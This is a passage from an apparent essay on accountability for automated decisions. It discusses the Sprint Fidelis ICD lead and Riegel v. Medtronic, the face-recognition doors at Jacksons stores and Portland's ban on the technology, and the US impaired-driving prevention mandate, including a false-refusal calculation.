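In October 2007, Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, a thin ICD lead that was prone to fracture. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them worldwide, and the company said fractures might have contributed to five deaths. A broken lead can fail to deliver a shock the patient needs. It can also produce electrical noise that the device counts as very fast beats, leading to repeated shocks in someone whose heart is beating normally. Removing a lead that has grown into a vein is dangerous, so many patients had to keep one they knew might break.

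Four months later, the US Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while his doctor was inflating it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices. A federal statute prevents states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Eight of the nine justices held that the statute barred Riegel's claims under state law, because a finding that the design was negligent would in effect add a state requirement.

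Justice Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, argued that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, while the FDA must weigh both. This is a reasonable worry about ICDs, where any threshold that saves some people will hurt others. But the FDA approves a device largely on what is known beforehand, and a lead may start to break only after thousands of people have it. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured patients' right to sue. The decision still allowed some claims, including those against a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements, and it did not protect a careless doctor from being sued.

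The Sprint Fidelis had premarket approval too. In 2009, a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' combined lawsuits, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010. That month Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle thousands of claims, without admitting liability, but no jury ever considered the lead's design in the dismissed cases.

Medtronic was still accountable in Bovens's sense, since the FDA could question it and impose consequences. But the patients had lost their own way of questioning the company, even if a stored recording proved that a broken lead had caused the shock. Katko, by contrast, had been able to question the Brineys under oath. The obstacle was a statute and the court's reading of it, not automation. Riegel's catheter made no decisions, and a doctor was inflating it by hand. Congress could amend the statute without requiring any change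 to ICDs.

### Whether people and machines share responsibility

Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that people and machines in automated therapy produce actions jointly, which they call co-agency. In their view, responsibility arises from the relations between people and machines and "cannot be attributed to discrete actors".

Kropp and Renner's main example is a composite case of a boy, Noah, who washes his hands compulsively. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. His therapists rely on sensor data they only partly understand, the technicians rely on the therapists' knowledge, and his family's behaviour affects the result. The wristband may also adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Kropp and Renner mention a pacemaker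 only briefly, as a device that intervenes by itself. An implanted defibrillator acts on the body far more forcefully than a wristband.

Co-agency does describe well how a wrong shock can happen. A doctor sets a low rate, the manufacturer's software fails to recognise atrial fibrillation, and the patient has stopped taking the tablets that would have kept the heart rate down. Missed medication was a cause of 23% of the inappropriate shocks in the Swedish study. An investigator who looked only for a software error would miss the other two causes. Several of Kropp and Renner's seven guidelines would help to prevent such shocks, including keeping designs open to revision and continually checking how devices are calibrated.

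Responsibility for the shock can still be divided afterwards, with the doctor answering for the setting and the manufacturer for the software, even though neither caused the shock alone. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands, and he thinks a forum can deal with it. The ICD also contributes to the shock, but counting it as a partner doesn't give the patient anyone else to question.

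Kropp and Renner see some of this danger and warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else is responsible. They accept that people, never the AI, authorise its use, and they do not claim to offer a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility. Their account would be most useful to a hospital deciding who should check what before it adopts a device. For a patient with a fractured Sprint Fidelis lead, it would dilute responsibility, because Medtronic, which designed the lead, could reply that responsibility lay with the network as a whole.

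## Shop doors that unlock by face recognition

The face recognition doors at Jacksons Food Stores, a convenience store chain based in Idaho, kept some people out to protect others, whereas an implanted defibrillator shocks the person it protects. The first door went live in southeast Portland, Oregon, in November 2018, according to Biometric Update's *The next battleground for facial recognition*, and by early 2020 the chain had them at three shops in the city and one in Tacoma, Washington. A wrong refusal does far less harm than a wrong shock, but unlike a patient, a customer refused by mistake has not consented and has at most read a sign.

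### How the door worked

In Portland, a camera hung above the entrance, beside a sign reading "Look at camera for entry. Facial recognition in use." In Tacoma, a recorded voice also told approaching customers to look up, the television station KIRO 7 reported. The software came from Blue Line Technology, a Missouri company founded by current and former police officers. They had tried it in 2017 at a MotoMart convenience store. Government Technology's *Trio of Cops Launch Facial Recognition System so They Could Prevent Crimes* reports that nobody could enter the store at night without looking into the camera.

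The software first had to find a face. If a mask or hood covered it, the door stayed locked. If the face was visible, the software compared it with stored images of people the shop had flagged for theft or other crimes. The door stayed locked for anyone who matched and unlocked for everyone else.

Jason Phebus, a regular who stopped by at about three in the morning, told the Portland station KGW that the door once stayed locked because of his hat. The software had treated him like a masked robber, and he yanked at the door until he realised he had to look up and move the hat. Medical masks and religious veils also cover the face, and someone who wears a veil may be unwilling to remove it for a camera.

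The shop's door stayed locked when the software found a match, whereas a match opens the Copenhagen passport gates. A false positive therefore kept out an innocent customer, and a false negative let in a flagged person. The passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, but the shop's software compared each customer with every face on its list, and each extra face is another chance of a wrong match. Techdirt's *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Facescan, No Service* (2019) argued that a short list compiled by staff should produce fewer errors of both kinds than a large database. That seems right for false positives. A short list also lets the shop miss fewer thieves by accepting looser matches without refusing many more innocent people, though it doesn't make a thief easier to recognise in bad light.

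In an announcement of the product, Blue Line Technology also described a version of the software with the opposite default. It admitted only people it recognised, which would suit a data centre or a hospital nursery. A shop depends on strangers, so its door had to open for unknown faces. The same recognition failure that would lock a parent out of a nursery would therefore let a thief into a shop.

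The Portland station KGW published a statement from Jacksons in *Jacksons provides more detail on use of facial recognition to enter store*. The company said the system ran only from 8 pm to 6 am and stored images for up to 48 hours on a server with no link to other databases, although it had made an exception in an earlier statement for images connected with a crime. A KGW reporter had previously tried the door on a Monday afternoon and walked straight in, probably because the system was off at that hour.

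### Who made the list and who could open the door

*When convenience meets surveillance* (*The Seattle Times*, 2019) reports that the software could recognise a suspect only after a store manager had flagged that person's image. The system did not collect names or draw on a criminal database. Blue Line's chief executive, Paul Brauss, said in KMOX's *Fenton company says its technology is helping stores shut the door* (2024) that an owner with several shops could share the data among them.

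A person made a decision about each individual on the list, but nobody examined the case again when that individual came back, and the lock refused entry automatically. The refusal is still easier to trace to a person than the shot that hit Katko, because a manager who flagged a face had chosen the particular person the lock would refuse.

A wrong refusal could start with the manager or with the software. If a manager saw a customer put her own phone back in her bag and flagged her as a thief, the software would recognise her correctly and the door would refuse her every night. The software might also confuse a stranger with somebody the manager had rightly flagged. Removing the woman from the list would solve the first problem, and requiring a closer match might solve the second, but neither customer could tell from outside which mistake had occurred. Burnis Herring, a customer in Tacoma,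 told KIRO 7 that the technology would let staff act on prejudice against people they didn't like.

Clerks inside could presumably open the door by hand, but Jacksons' statements do not mention a release button or any rule about when to use one. Blue Line announced that the system would alert its user whenever it refused someone, so staff might have known that a person was waiting. But the lock is meant to protect the clerk, who has little reason at three in the morning to open the door for a stranger the software has just matched to a robber. This makes a manual override less useful as a check on the software.

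KGW asked Jacksons which crimes led to a ban and whether someone could appeal after a misidentification. The company did not return KGW's emails, and later issued a statement that gave the hours and the storage period but answered neither question. It said that the system had been active for a year and that "no one has been denied access" in that time. Jacksons presumably did not count Phebus, since he got in after moving his hat.

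### The claim that the software never made a mistake

Tom Sawyer, one of Blue Line's founders, told *The Seattle Times* that the software had never misidentified anyone. He could know this only if somebody had checked both the refusals and the admissions. An innocent customer who finds the door locked may assume the shop is closed and leave without complaining, and the shop may delete the picture two days later. Admitting a flagged thief is also a misidentification, and staff will notice it only if they recognise the thief themselves.

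If Jacksons was right that the Portland door refused nobody for a year, it produced neither false positives nor correct refusals in that time. The company's statement is consistent with either the people on the list staying away or the software missing them when they came.

A proper test would put volunteers on the list and send them to the door at night along with other people, some in hats and glasses. An independent tester would count wrong refusals and wrong admissions separately for women and men and for different ethnic groups, and would publish the threshold and the length of the list. The test would need to be large, because even if 3,000 innocent people were all let in, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be about one in a thousand. The shop could also keep a picture of each refusal for someone to check later, much as cardiologists check the recordings from a defibrillator,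 although this would mean storing more faces for longer.

Blue Line's crime figures need similar caution. Sawyer said in 2019 that the more than 20 retail companies using the software had reported a 95% fall in police calls and half as much shoplifting. Brauss gave the same 95% figure in 2024. Neither man compared these shops with similar ones that had ordinary doors. Shops are likely to buy such a system after an especially bad period, which might have ended anyway. Phebus also said that the Portland shop used to be packed very early in the morning and was now almost empty. Fewer visitors would mean fewer calls to the police, however well the software recognised faces.

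### Errors by race and sex

The best-known independent figures on error rates come from a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the algorithms in the study had higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people than for white people, sometimes more than 100 times higher, and misidentified women more often than men. Larkins Vacura Kayser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the law firm filed against Jacksons on behalf of two customers, cites a news report on the study.

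These figures are seven years old, and a range across many algorithms can't show how one product performs. The effect of a ratio also depends on the underlying error rate. If a system wrongly matches one white customer in ten million, a rate a hundred times higher for Black customers is still only one in 100,000. If it wrongly matches one white customer in ten thousand, the same ratio means that it locks out one Black customer in a hundred by mistake.

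Conditions outside a shop may make errors more likely. According to the complaint, convenience stores often have low-resolution cameras and imperfect lighting. Blue Line received a patent in 2019 for a method for handling poor lighting and awkward head positions, but the patent doesn't show how well the method worked on a forecourt at night.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that face recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches. The agency said they were more frequent at stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, as Biometric Update reported. Unlike laboratory results, these matches also reflect problems in the shops, such as bad pictures and careless entries on the list. Erwin (2015), in *Living by Algorithm*, points out that even experts may be unable to tell whether the database or the recognition software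 is causing a run of false positives. Biased software could therefore be mistaken for a manager who suspects Black customers too readily, or the reverse.

### A yes or no instead of a conversation

Lianos and Douglas (2000), in *Dangerization and the End of Deviance*, argue that automated environments replace negotiation with a yes or no. As with Macnish's ticket barriers, there is nobody to persuade. A machine checks only whether the person has what it requires, such as a valid card or code. Manners make no difference, so a ticket barrier refuses even a polite passenger who has lost her ticket.

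Lianos and Douglas think this affects how people regard one another as well as how they get through barriers. In sociology, a deviant is usually someone whom others judge to have broken a shared norm. A machine can separate valid users from invalid ones without that judgement, hence the "end of deviance" in their title. "Dangerization" is their term for a growing tendency to see the world in terms of threats. If institutions screen everybody for possible danger, people have fewer dealings in which they might learn to trust strangers, and more reason to see them as risks.

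The door at Jacksons fits the first part of this well. Phebus had no chance to explain that he was a regular on his way to work, and could only change what the camera saw. A person on the list could not do even that, because they would have needed a different face.

The Jacksons door fits the end of deviance less well. A ticket barrier keeps out anyone without a ticket, whether or not they have done anything wrong, but the Jacksons door admitted anyone whose face was visible unless a manager had judged them to be a thief. The software also made that judgement last longer. A guard might forget a face or forgive a teenager after a few months, whereas the door would stay locked to that person until somebody edited the list.

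A refused customer could still have knocked on the glass and argued with the clerk, but they would have started at a disadvantage, because the software had already rejected them and the clerk would have been frightened. Negotiation can also be unfair, since human guards and camera operators discriminate too. A confident, well-dressed customer may talk their way past a guard who would turn away a poorer person with an equally good explanation.

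A locked door may also be safer for everyone. *When convenience meets surveillance* cites a trade publication's count of 424 violent deaths in US stores in 2017. It also describes a video from a shop in Yakima, Washington, where two masked people ran off after a door using Blue Line's system failed to open. If a clerk had refused them in person, someone might have been hurt. The locked door also spares an innocent customer a public accusation. An intercom beside it would keep most of this safety and still let a wrongly refused customer explain. Whether customers can negotiate therefore depends on how the owner sets up the entrance, and automation doesn't have to prevent it.

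### Surveillance that acts on people

Andrejevic's *Automating Surveillance* (2019) starts from the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. An inspector in a central tower can see into every cell without being seen. Because a prisoner never knows whether anyone is looking, he has to behave as if someone always is. The French philosopher Michel Foucault treated this as a model of how modern institutions discipline people, who internalise the watcher's gaze and begin to control themselves. Governing this way takes few resources, since the tower could even be empty as long as the prisoners still believed an inspector was there.

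Andrejevic argues that automated surveillance must be constant, but that the people being watched don't need to know about it. Its purpose is to detect what someone is about to do and intervene before they do it, so it doesn't depend on people restraining themselves. It can therefore work against a terrorist who doesn't care about being watched and so can't be deterred. His examples include drone strikes and predictive policing.

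Andrejevic identifies three features of this kind of surveillance. The first is operationalism, meaning that the system acts on what it detects. An ordinary security camera deters theft by being visible, whereas an operational system sends the police or locks the door.

Environmentality means controlling people through their surroundings instead of through training or persuasion. A speed limit depends on drivers obeying it, but a self-driving car can be built so that it cannot speed, whatever the passenger thinks of the limit.

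Framelessness means that nobody decides in advance which information is relevant or where collection should stop. Any detail might predict something, so there is always a reason to add more sensors and put them in new places. When the system makes a mistake, its operators conclude that they need more data. Andrejevic thinks the logical end of this is to automate judgement, leaving less room for political argument about how to treat people. He doesn't expect anyone to collect complete information, but he fears institutions will act as though they could.

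The lock at Jacksons is operational in his sense, and the Yakima video shows a similar lock working. But the company says the Portland door never had to refuse anyone in its first year. Jacksons said that crime had fallen dramatically and that its experience supported Blue Line's view that the notice at the entrance deters crime. Brauss gave the same explanation in 2024, saying that a customer whom the system asks to look up will think "they're going to know who I am." If the door really refused nobody, any reduction in crime it caused must have come from people's expectations, which makes it much more like Bentham's tower than a drone strike.

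This is consistent with Andrejevic's claim that automated surveillance develops alongside older forms without displacing them. Deterrence falls short of the discipline Foucault had in mind, because a shoplifter who sees the sign and walks to another shop has not learned to control himself. The sign might also have deterred fewer people if the door had no lock. Still, the lock alone is not enough to conclude that being watched had stopped mattering.

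Environmentality, the control of people through their surroundings, describes the door better. An ordinary lock also controls people this way, but it keeps out everyone without a key. A face-recognition door could open for one customer and stay locked for the next, without having to persuade either of them.

The term "framelessness" poorly described the Portland system, which used one camera and a short list, ran at night and deleted data after 48 hours. It fits some other shops better. Two grocers told Grocery Dive that the face recognition in their stores also let them track when employees arrived for work, and one reported sometimes using it to see who was late. The cameras were there to catch thieves, and using them to supervise staff required no new equipment.

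Like Andrejevic, Erwin treats smart surveillance more as a way of sorting people in or out than of training them. But he thinks theorists on both sides of the panopticon debate give too little weight to how often these systems err. The Jacksons case supports his criticism, because it matters little to a customer mistaken for someone else whether the door disciplined people or only blocked them.

### Portland's ban and the lawsuit against Jacksons

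On 9 September 2020, Portland's city council voted unanimously to ban face recognition by city bureaus and by private businesses in places open to the public. The ban for businesses took effect on 1 January 2021. The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* cites false identification of women and people of colour, along with concerns about privacy and civil liberties. It makes exceptions for complying with other laws, for unlocking one's own phone or work device, and for face detection on social media.

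The ordinance covers "automated or semi-automated processes", so Jacksons could not have complied by asking a clerk to confirm each match. Jacksons also insisted that its door used a matching system, not an identification system. That distinction would not have helped, because the ordinance defines face recognition as comparing a face with stored images, whether or not the shop knows any names. The council objected to scanning everyone who came to the door, which would have continued even if a clerk had reviewed the few matches.

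Businesses fought the ban. Amazon spent $24,000 lobbying against it, according to Kaye in *Banned in PDX*, a podcast about the legislation. Kaye also reported that a convenience store chain with face recognition at several Portland shops was considering closing them at night. Jacksons had already said that it was testing the door at its Grand Avenue shop as an alternative to possibly closing the shop. Closing would shut out every customer, so the ban might have harmed innocent night-time customers more than the door did. But the door required everyone who wanted to shop there at night to submit to a scan, and the council had reason to count that as a harm even to the people it let in.

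Brian Norby and Jacqueline May filed the first lawsuit under the ordinance on 1 December 2022, alleging that Jacksons had kept using the technology at three shops after the ban. Both had visited the same store on 5 January 2021, four days after the ban began, according to Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts*. They alleged that the system had scanned them illegally, and they sought at least $10 million for themselves and other customers. The case moved to federal court in January 2023. Jacksons did not answer an inquiry about it from the trade publication C-Store Dive.

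A person injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 for each day of violation, whichever is greater. Stein notes in *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* that it is unclear how this applies to a whole class of customers. Each customer might be able to claim for every day the system ran illegally, or only for the days it scanned them. The suit was filed 699 days after the ban began, so if the system ran throughout, a customer who went in once could claim $699,000 under the first reading and $1,000 under the second.

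The ordinance makes a shop accountable by Bovens's definition, because a court can require the owner to explain and to pay. Customers also do not have to prove how the software classified them, which would be difficult once the shop had deleted the images. But the ordinance holds the owner to account for using face recognition at all, so in a city without a ban, a customer wrongly refused by such a door would need another legal claim, such as discrimination, and would probably have to find out why the door stayed shut.

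### Alerts to staff and locked doors

Other retailers use face recognition without connecting it to a lock. Grocery Outlet, a discount chain, uses software called SAFR Guard at several stores around San Francisco. When a face matches the watchlist, the system notifies an employee, who decides what to do, so the process is only partly automated. KQED's *Grocery Outlet Scans Your Face While You Shop* (2026) notes that California allows stores to use face recognition if they notify customers. San Francisco's 2019 ban applies only to city agencies. Mission Local (2026) found signs at four of the chain's five stores in the city, but two of them were hard to read because their background was transparent.

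Having an employee decide doesn't necessarily protect an innocent shopper. Rite Aid's system sent alerts to staff, and the FTC alleged that employees followed, searched or publicly accused people who had done nothing wrong. The agency faulted the company for lacking reasonable safeguards against false positives (Perkins Coie, *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5*, 2024). Meyer (2023) reported that an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

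Blue Line's software can also send alerts. In Biometric Update's *Using facial recognition to prevent shoplifting, workplace violence*, a shop owner in Kirkwood, Missouri, described how his staff responded to them: "we follow them around and we sort of hound them out of the store". A wrongly matched shopper would probably prefer a locked door to being followed and hounded out. An employee can correct a wrong match only by comparing the two faces carefully and being willing to disbelieve the alert.

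Silently refusing to unlock a door is gentler than accusing a customer of stealing, but it is less likely to produce the complaints that lead an agency to investigate. The customer outside may never learn that the software matched them to anybody, while someone accused by an employee knows about it and can complain to the company or a regulator, perhaps with witnesses.

Refusals become more serious when shops share their lists. In 2022 the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to Britain's data protection regulator about Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain using a system called Facewatch. According to Fortune (2022), the group objected that the chain was putting customers on secret lists without due process, so that several stores might refuse to sell them food. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write San Francisco's 2019 ban, says that SAFR Guard also builds a database across the retailers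 that use it. The company replies that it holds data only on people whom a retailer has listed after an incident and immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. Its policy allows it to keep a suspect's record for up to 12 months, so a manager's mistake at one shop could get someone turned away from others for as long as a year.

Illinois requires consent for face scans instead of banning them. In 2025 a customer there sued Home Depot, alleging that cameras at its self-checkouts had scanned his face without permission. According to PetaPixel (2025), he is seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation of the state's biometric privacy law and $5,000 for each deliberate one. A consent law works only if customers can refuse the scan and still shop. At Grocery Outlet, they can ask the company to delete their data or stay out of the store. Hepner points out that many of its customers have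 low incomes and may not be able to buy food as cheaply anywhere else.

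## Cars that would refuse an impaired driver

A US law passed in 2021 calls for cars that would check everyone who sits in the driver's seat, unlike the door at Jacksons, which refused people whom a manager had put on a list. The car would refuse to start, or would restrict the driving, if the person seemed impaired. No carmaker yet sells a car that meets the law, so people arguing about it rely on estimates and imagined cases instead of records of what went wrong.

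### What section 24220 requires

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to write a federal safety standard that would put impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's description of two kinds of system. One monitors how a person drives to identify whether they may be impaired, and the other detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in most states. A carmaker could use either or both, but the system must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", so a warning alone would not comply.

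The system must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the people in the car. This rules out the ignition interlock, a device that convicted drunk drivers have to blow into before their car will start.

The law is named after a Michigan family. In January 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal blood alcohol limit hit their car in Lexington, Kentucky, and killed two parents and their three children, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Rana Abbas Taylor, the sister of one of the parents, has campaigned for the technology since then.

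An alcohol sensor checks whether a driver is over the legal limit, but the description of the monitoring system does not mention alcohol. The monitoring system might therefore classify a nurse who was falling asleep on her way home from a night shift as impaired, even though she had drunk nothing. Stopping her might well be sensible, but it would not prevent drunk driving.

### What the sensors measure

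Since 2008, NHTSA has worked with the non-profit Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety on a research programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). Its engineers are developing a breath sensor and a touch sensor.

The breath sensor draws in air from near the driver and passes infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both. Because people breathe out carbon dioxide at a fairly predictable concentration, the software can use the measured level to work out how much the air in the car has diluted the breath, and then estimate how much alcohol the undiluted breath contained. The sensor also has to separate the driver's breath from the passengers', which is a serious difficulty when a sober driver is taking drunk passengers home.

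The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin and analyses the light that comes back, which varies with the amount of alcohol in the tissue. It could sit in the engine start button, as Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* explains. The driver would touch the button anyway, so the test would add no step. But a sober friend might press it for a drunk driver, unless the car could identify whose finger it was.

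A driver monitoring system looks for the effects of alcohol by tracking the driver's eyes and face with a camera and using the car's data to measure how much the car drifts within its lane. NHTSA found that most existing camera systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. Several of these conditions can resemble drunkenness, and Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026), an opinion piece against the law, adds stress, prescription medicines, diabetes and neurological disorders to the list.

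A system that relies on steering also cannot detect impairment until the car is moving. A car that detects alcohol before setting off can stay where it is, but one that detects signs of impairment on a motorway has to respond in traffic, with a driver who may be drunk. NHTSA warns that stopping in the lane could have "significant unintended consequences". Slowing down gradually or steering to the hard shoulder might be safer, though reaching the shoulder would require a car that can steer itself reliably.

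In two reviews published in 2024, NHTSA found no commercial product that could detect alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. Several states have put DADSS breath sensors in government vehicles, but this version is not yet passive because the driver has to direct a breath at the sensor.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The law gave the government three years to issue a final rule, until 15 November 2024. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct comments, but it missed the deadline. In its February 2026 report, the agency gave no date for a rule and said its findings had not changed materially since its December 2024 report. In *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column dated 24 October 2026, Fix (2026) wrote that the agency had not even formally proposed a rule.

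The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if no standard can yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. It also gives carmakers two to three years to comply after the final rule is issued, so even a rule issued at the end of 2026 would not bind them before the end of 2028.

NHTSA says it still intends to issue the standard. Part of the delay comes from another statute, the Safety Act, which requires tests objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass. Testing a breath sensor requires a repeatable sample of alcohol-laden breath, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates an intoxicated person breathing out, and it is exploring a similar device for touch sensors. The next step is to test sensors inside cars, but no production car has one, and carmakers have little reason to install them before they know what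 the standard will require.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, plans to add features that prevent impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. A bill introduced in December 2025 and listed on BillTrack50 would offer a cash prize for passive technology that is ready to go into cars. It was in committee in February 2026.

Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment from the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie that would have cut off the rule's funding. Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in voting against the amendment, and that a separate repeal bill had stalled. In the spring, the Texas Republican Chip Roy tried to attach a repeal to a bill renewing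 foreign surveillance powers, according to Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*.

Congress must also pass a transport budget each year, which gives opponents further chances. A House committee approved the 2027 bill by 34 votes to 27 on 3 June (Kilcarr, 2026, *House Appropriations Approves FY 2027 THUD Bill*). Senate appropriators released their version on 16 November (MeriTalk, *Senate Appropriators Push FAA to Accelerate Air Traffic Control Modernization*). Government funding is due to run out on 11 December, so Congress might have to pass a stopgap first (Neenan, 2026, *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*).

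Under what many people call the "kill switch" law, software in the car would decide whether to refuse a driver, making the refusal fully automated. Mondaq's explainer points out that the statute therefore gives officials no power to turn off a car remotely, though some people believe it does.

### How many sober drivers would be refused

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 trips, 1% have an impaired driver, and the system detects 99% of impaired drivers. It blocks 9,900 of their trips and allows 100. The other 990,000 trips have sober drivers, and the number it blocks by mistake depends on how reliably it recognises that a driver is sober.

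| Sober drivers the system lets drive | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

A system that lets 99% of sober people drive wrongly refuses ten times as many as one that lets 99.9% drive. When the less accurate system refuses a driver, that driver is as likely to be sober as impaired.

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, according to a survey that NHTSA cites. At the hypothetical rates, the more accurate system would wrongly refuse about 225 million of these trips, and the less accurate one about 2.25 billion.

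The assumption that 1% of drivers are impaired also overstates how often refusals would be correct. NHTSA cites an official estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, which would be about one trip in 1,800. That estimate relies on what people admit in surveys, so the true number may be higher. If it is right, the more accurate system would correctly refuse about 126 million trips a year and wrongly refuse about 227 million, so nearly two in three refusals would be mistakes.

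NHTSA warns, more mildly, that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers refused and impaired drivers missed. It does not give the calculation, and an error on one trip in a thousand would come to 227 million. The lower figure could still be right if errors cluster around the legal limit. A good alcohol sensor might confuse 0.07 with 0.08 fairly often but almost never classify someone who has drunk nothing as drunk. Most of the drivers it wrongly refused would then have been drinking, and many sober drivers would never be wrongly refused. A camera's errors might instead fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a man with a drooping eyelid who is refused every morning.

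The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, told regulators that even one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of unimpaired drivers a day. At 227 billion trips a year, that would be about 62,000 a day. NHTSA says it knows of no technology whose maker claims anything close to 99.9% accuracy.

All this has to be weighed against the deaths the technology could prevent. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the 0.08 blood alcohol limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths. NHTSA estimates that alcohol was a causal factor in 94% of such crashes. Section 24220 cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. To prevent that many, it would have to work well and be in nearly every car, which would take well over a decade after the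 rule because people keep their cars for a long time.

If the technology saved 9,400 people a year and wrongly refused 227 million trips, there would be about 24,000 wrong refusals for every life saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each refusal does. If the driver waits a minute and tries again, 24,000 refusals add up to less than 17 days of waiting, which is a very small loss compared with a life. If each refusal means a lost day of work, the total is about a hundred working years, and some of the people affected would lose their jobs or miss a medical appointment.

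A second test would therefore help greatly. If a car refused only drivers who failed twice, and errors on the two tests were independent, wrong refusals would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, or about 227,000 wrong refusals a year. The share of impaired drivers detected would fall only from 99% to 98%. But the errors would not always be independent. Alcohol from mouthwash disappears from the breath after a while, but a neurological condition will look the same on camera ten minutes later.

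A defibrillator's errors all fall on the patient, but a car's can fall on different people. A sober driver is the one affected by a wrongful refusal, while the person killed when the system misses a drunk driver may be a stranger in another vehicle. Drunk drivers would benefit from the system too, since they are many of the people who die in these crashes, and so would sober drivers, since any of them could be hit by a drunk driver. A careful driver who never drinks might accept an occasional wrong refusal in exchange for safer roads, much as people accept a queue at airport security, but probably not if the mistakes always fell on her.

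### Whether to make an offence impossible

Section 24220 changes both how the law deals with drunk driving and how often the police catch it. Edward Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, distinguishes two ways for a government to regulate conduct. It can forbid something and punish whoever does it, as with a speed limit, or it can change people's surroundings so that they have less opportunity to do it, as with a speed hump. Deducting income tax from wages likewise leaves employees little chance to evade it. Cheng calls the first method regulation by fiat and thinks legislators rely on it too much, since it works poorly against common offences that the police seldom detect.

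Drunk driving fits this description because millions of trips go undetected. A structural law also benefits the person it restrains. Someone whose car won't start can take a taxi home and avoid a conviction, a lost licence and the risk of killing someone. There is also no roadside stop, where an officer might treat a Black driver worse than a white one.

Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examines designs that aim to remove the opportunity to commit a crime, including DADSS. A speed hump makes speeding unpleasant but still possible for a driver willing to damage the car, whereas a car that will not move leaves the driver no choice. Because such a design does not rely on persuasion or fear, it can stop someone too drunk to think about prison. It also has to identify correctly who would be breaking the law by driving, because it acts before there is any offence for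 a court to examine.

Roger Brownsword (2005), in *Code, Control, and Choice*, is concerned about people who would have obeyed the law anyway. A law states what people ought to do, but they still decide whether to do it. Someone who leaves the car outside the pub because driving would endanger others has done the right thing for a good reason. If the car won't start, they don't have that choice. Brownsword thinks a moral community depends on its members having the chance to choose what is right, so taking that chance away is a loss even if nobody commits the offence any more.

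This seems a real loss, but a small one for drunk driving. The driver still has to decide whether to drink before a journey and whether to ask a sober friend to press the start button. A person killed by a drunk driver loses every later choice. Abbas Taylor said that her side measures delay "by number of lives lost", and it would be hard to tell her that regulators should accept those deaths to preserve drivers' opportunities to resist temptation.

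Brownsword's objection becomes stronger as such designs multiply. If cars, phones and shop tills all prevented their users from breaking rules, people would get little practice in following rules out of conviction. Lianos and Douglas had a similar worry about machines that replace negotiation with a yes or no. Some laws deserve to be broken. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955, her arrest helped bring down the law, and a bus designed to make her refusal impossible would have protected segregation from that challenge. This argument has little force against section 24220, since nobody needs to drive drunk to protest, but it is a good reason not to treat the section as a model for every offence.

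The Distilled Spirits Council, which represents alcohol producers, defends the technology by comparing it to seat belts and airbags. Like them, it works without the driver's permission and without sending information to anyone. But a seat belt doesn't stop a journey, and an airbag acts only after a crash has begun. A car that won't move is more like the shop door, though still far milder than automatic force used on offenders.

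### The driver who has to get away

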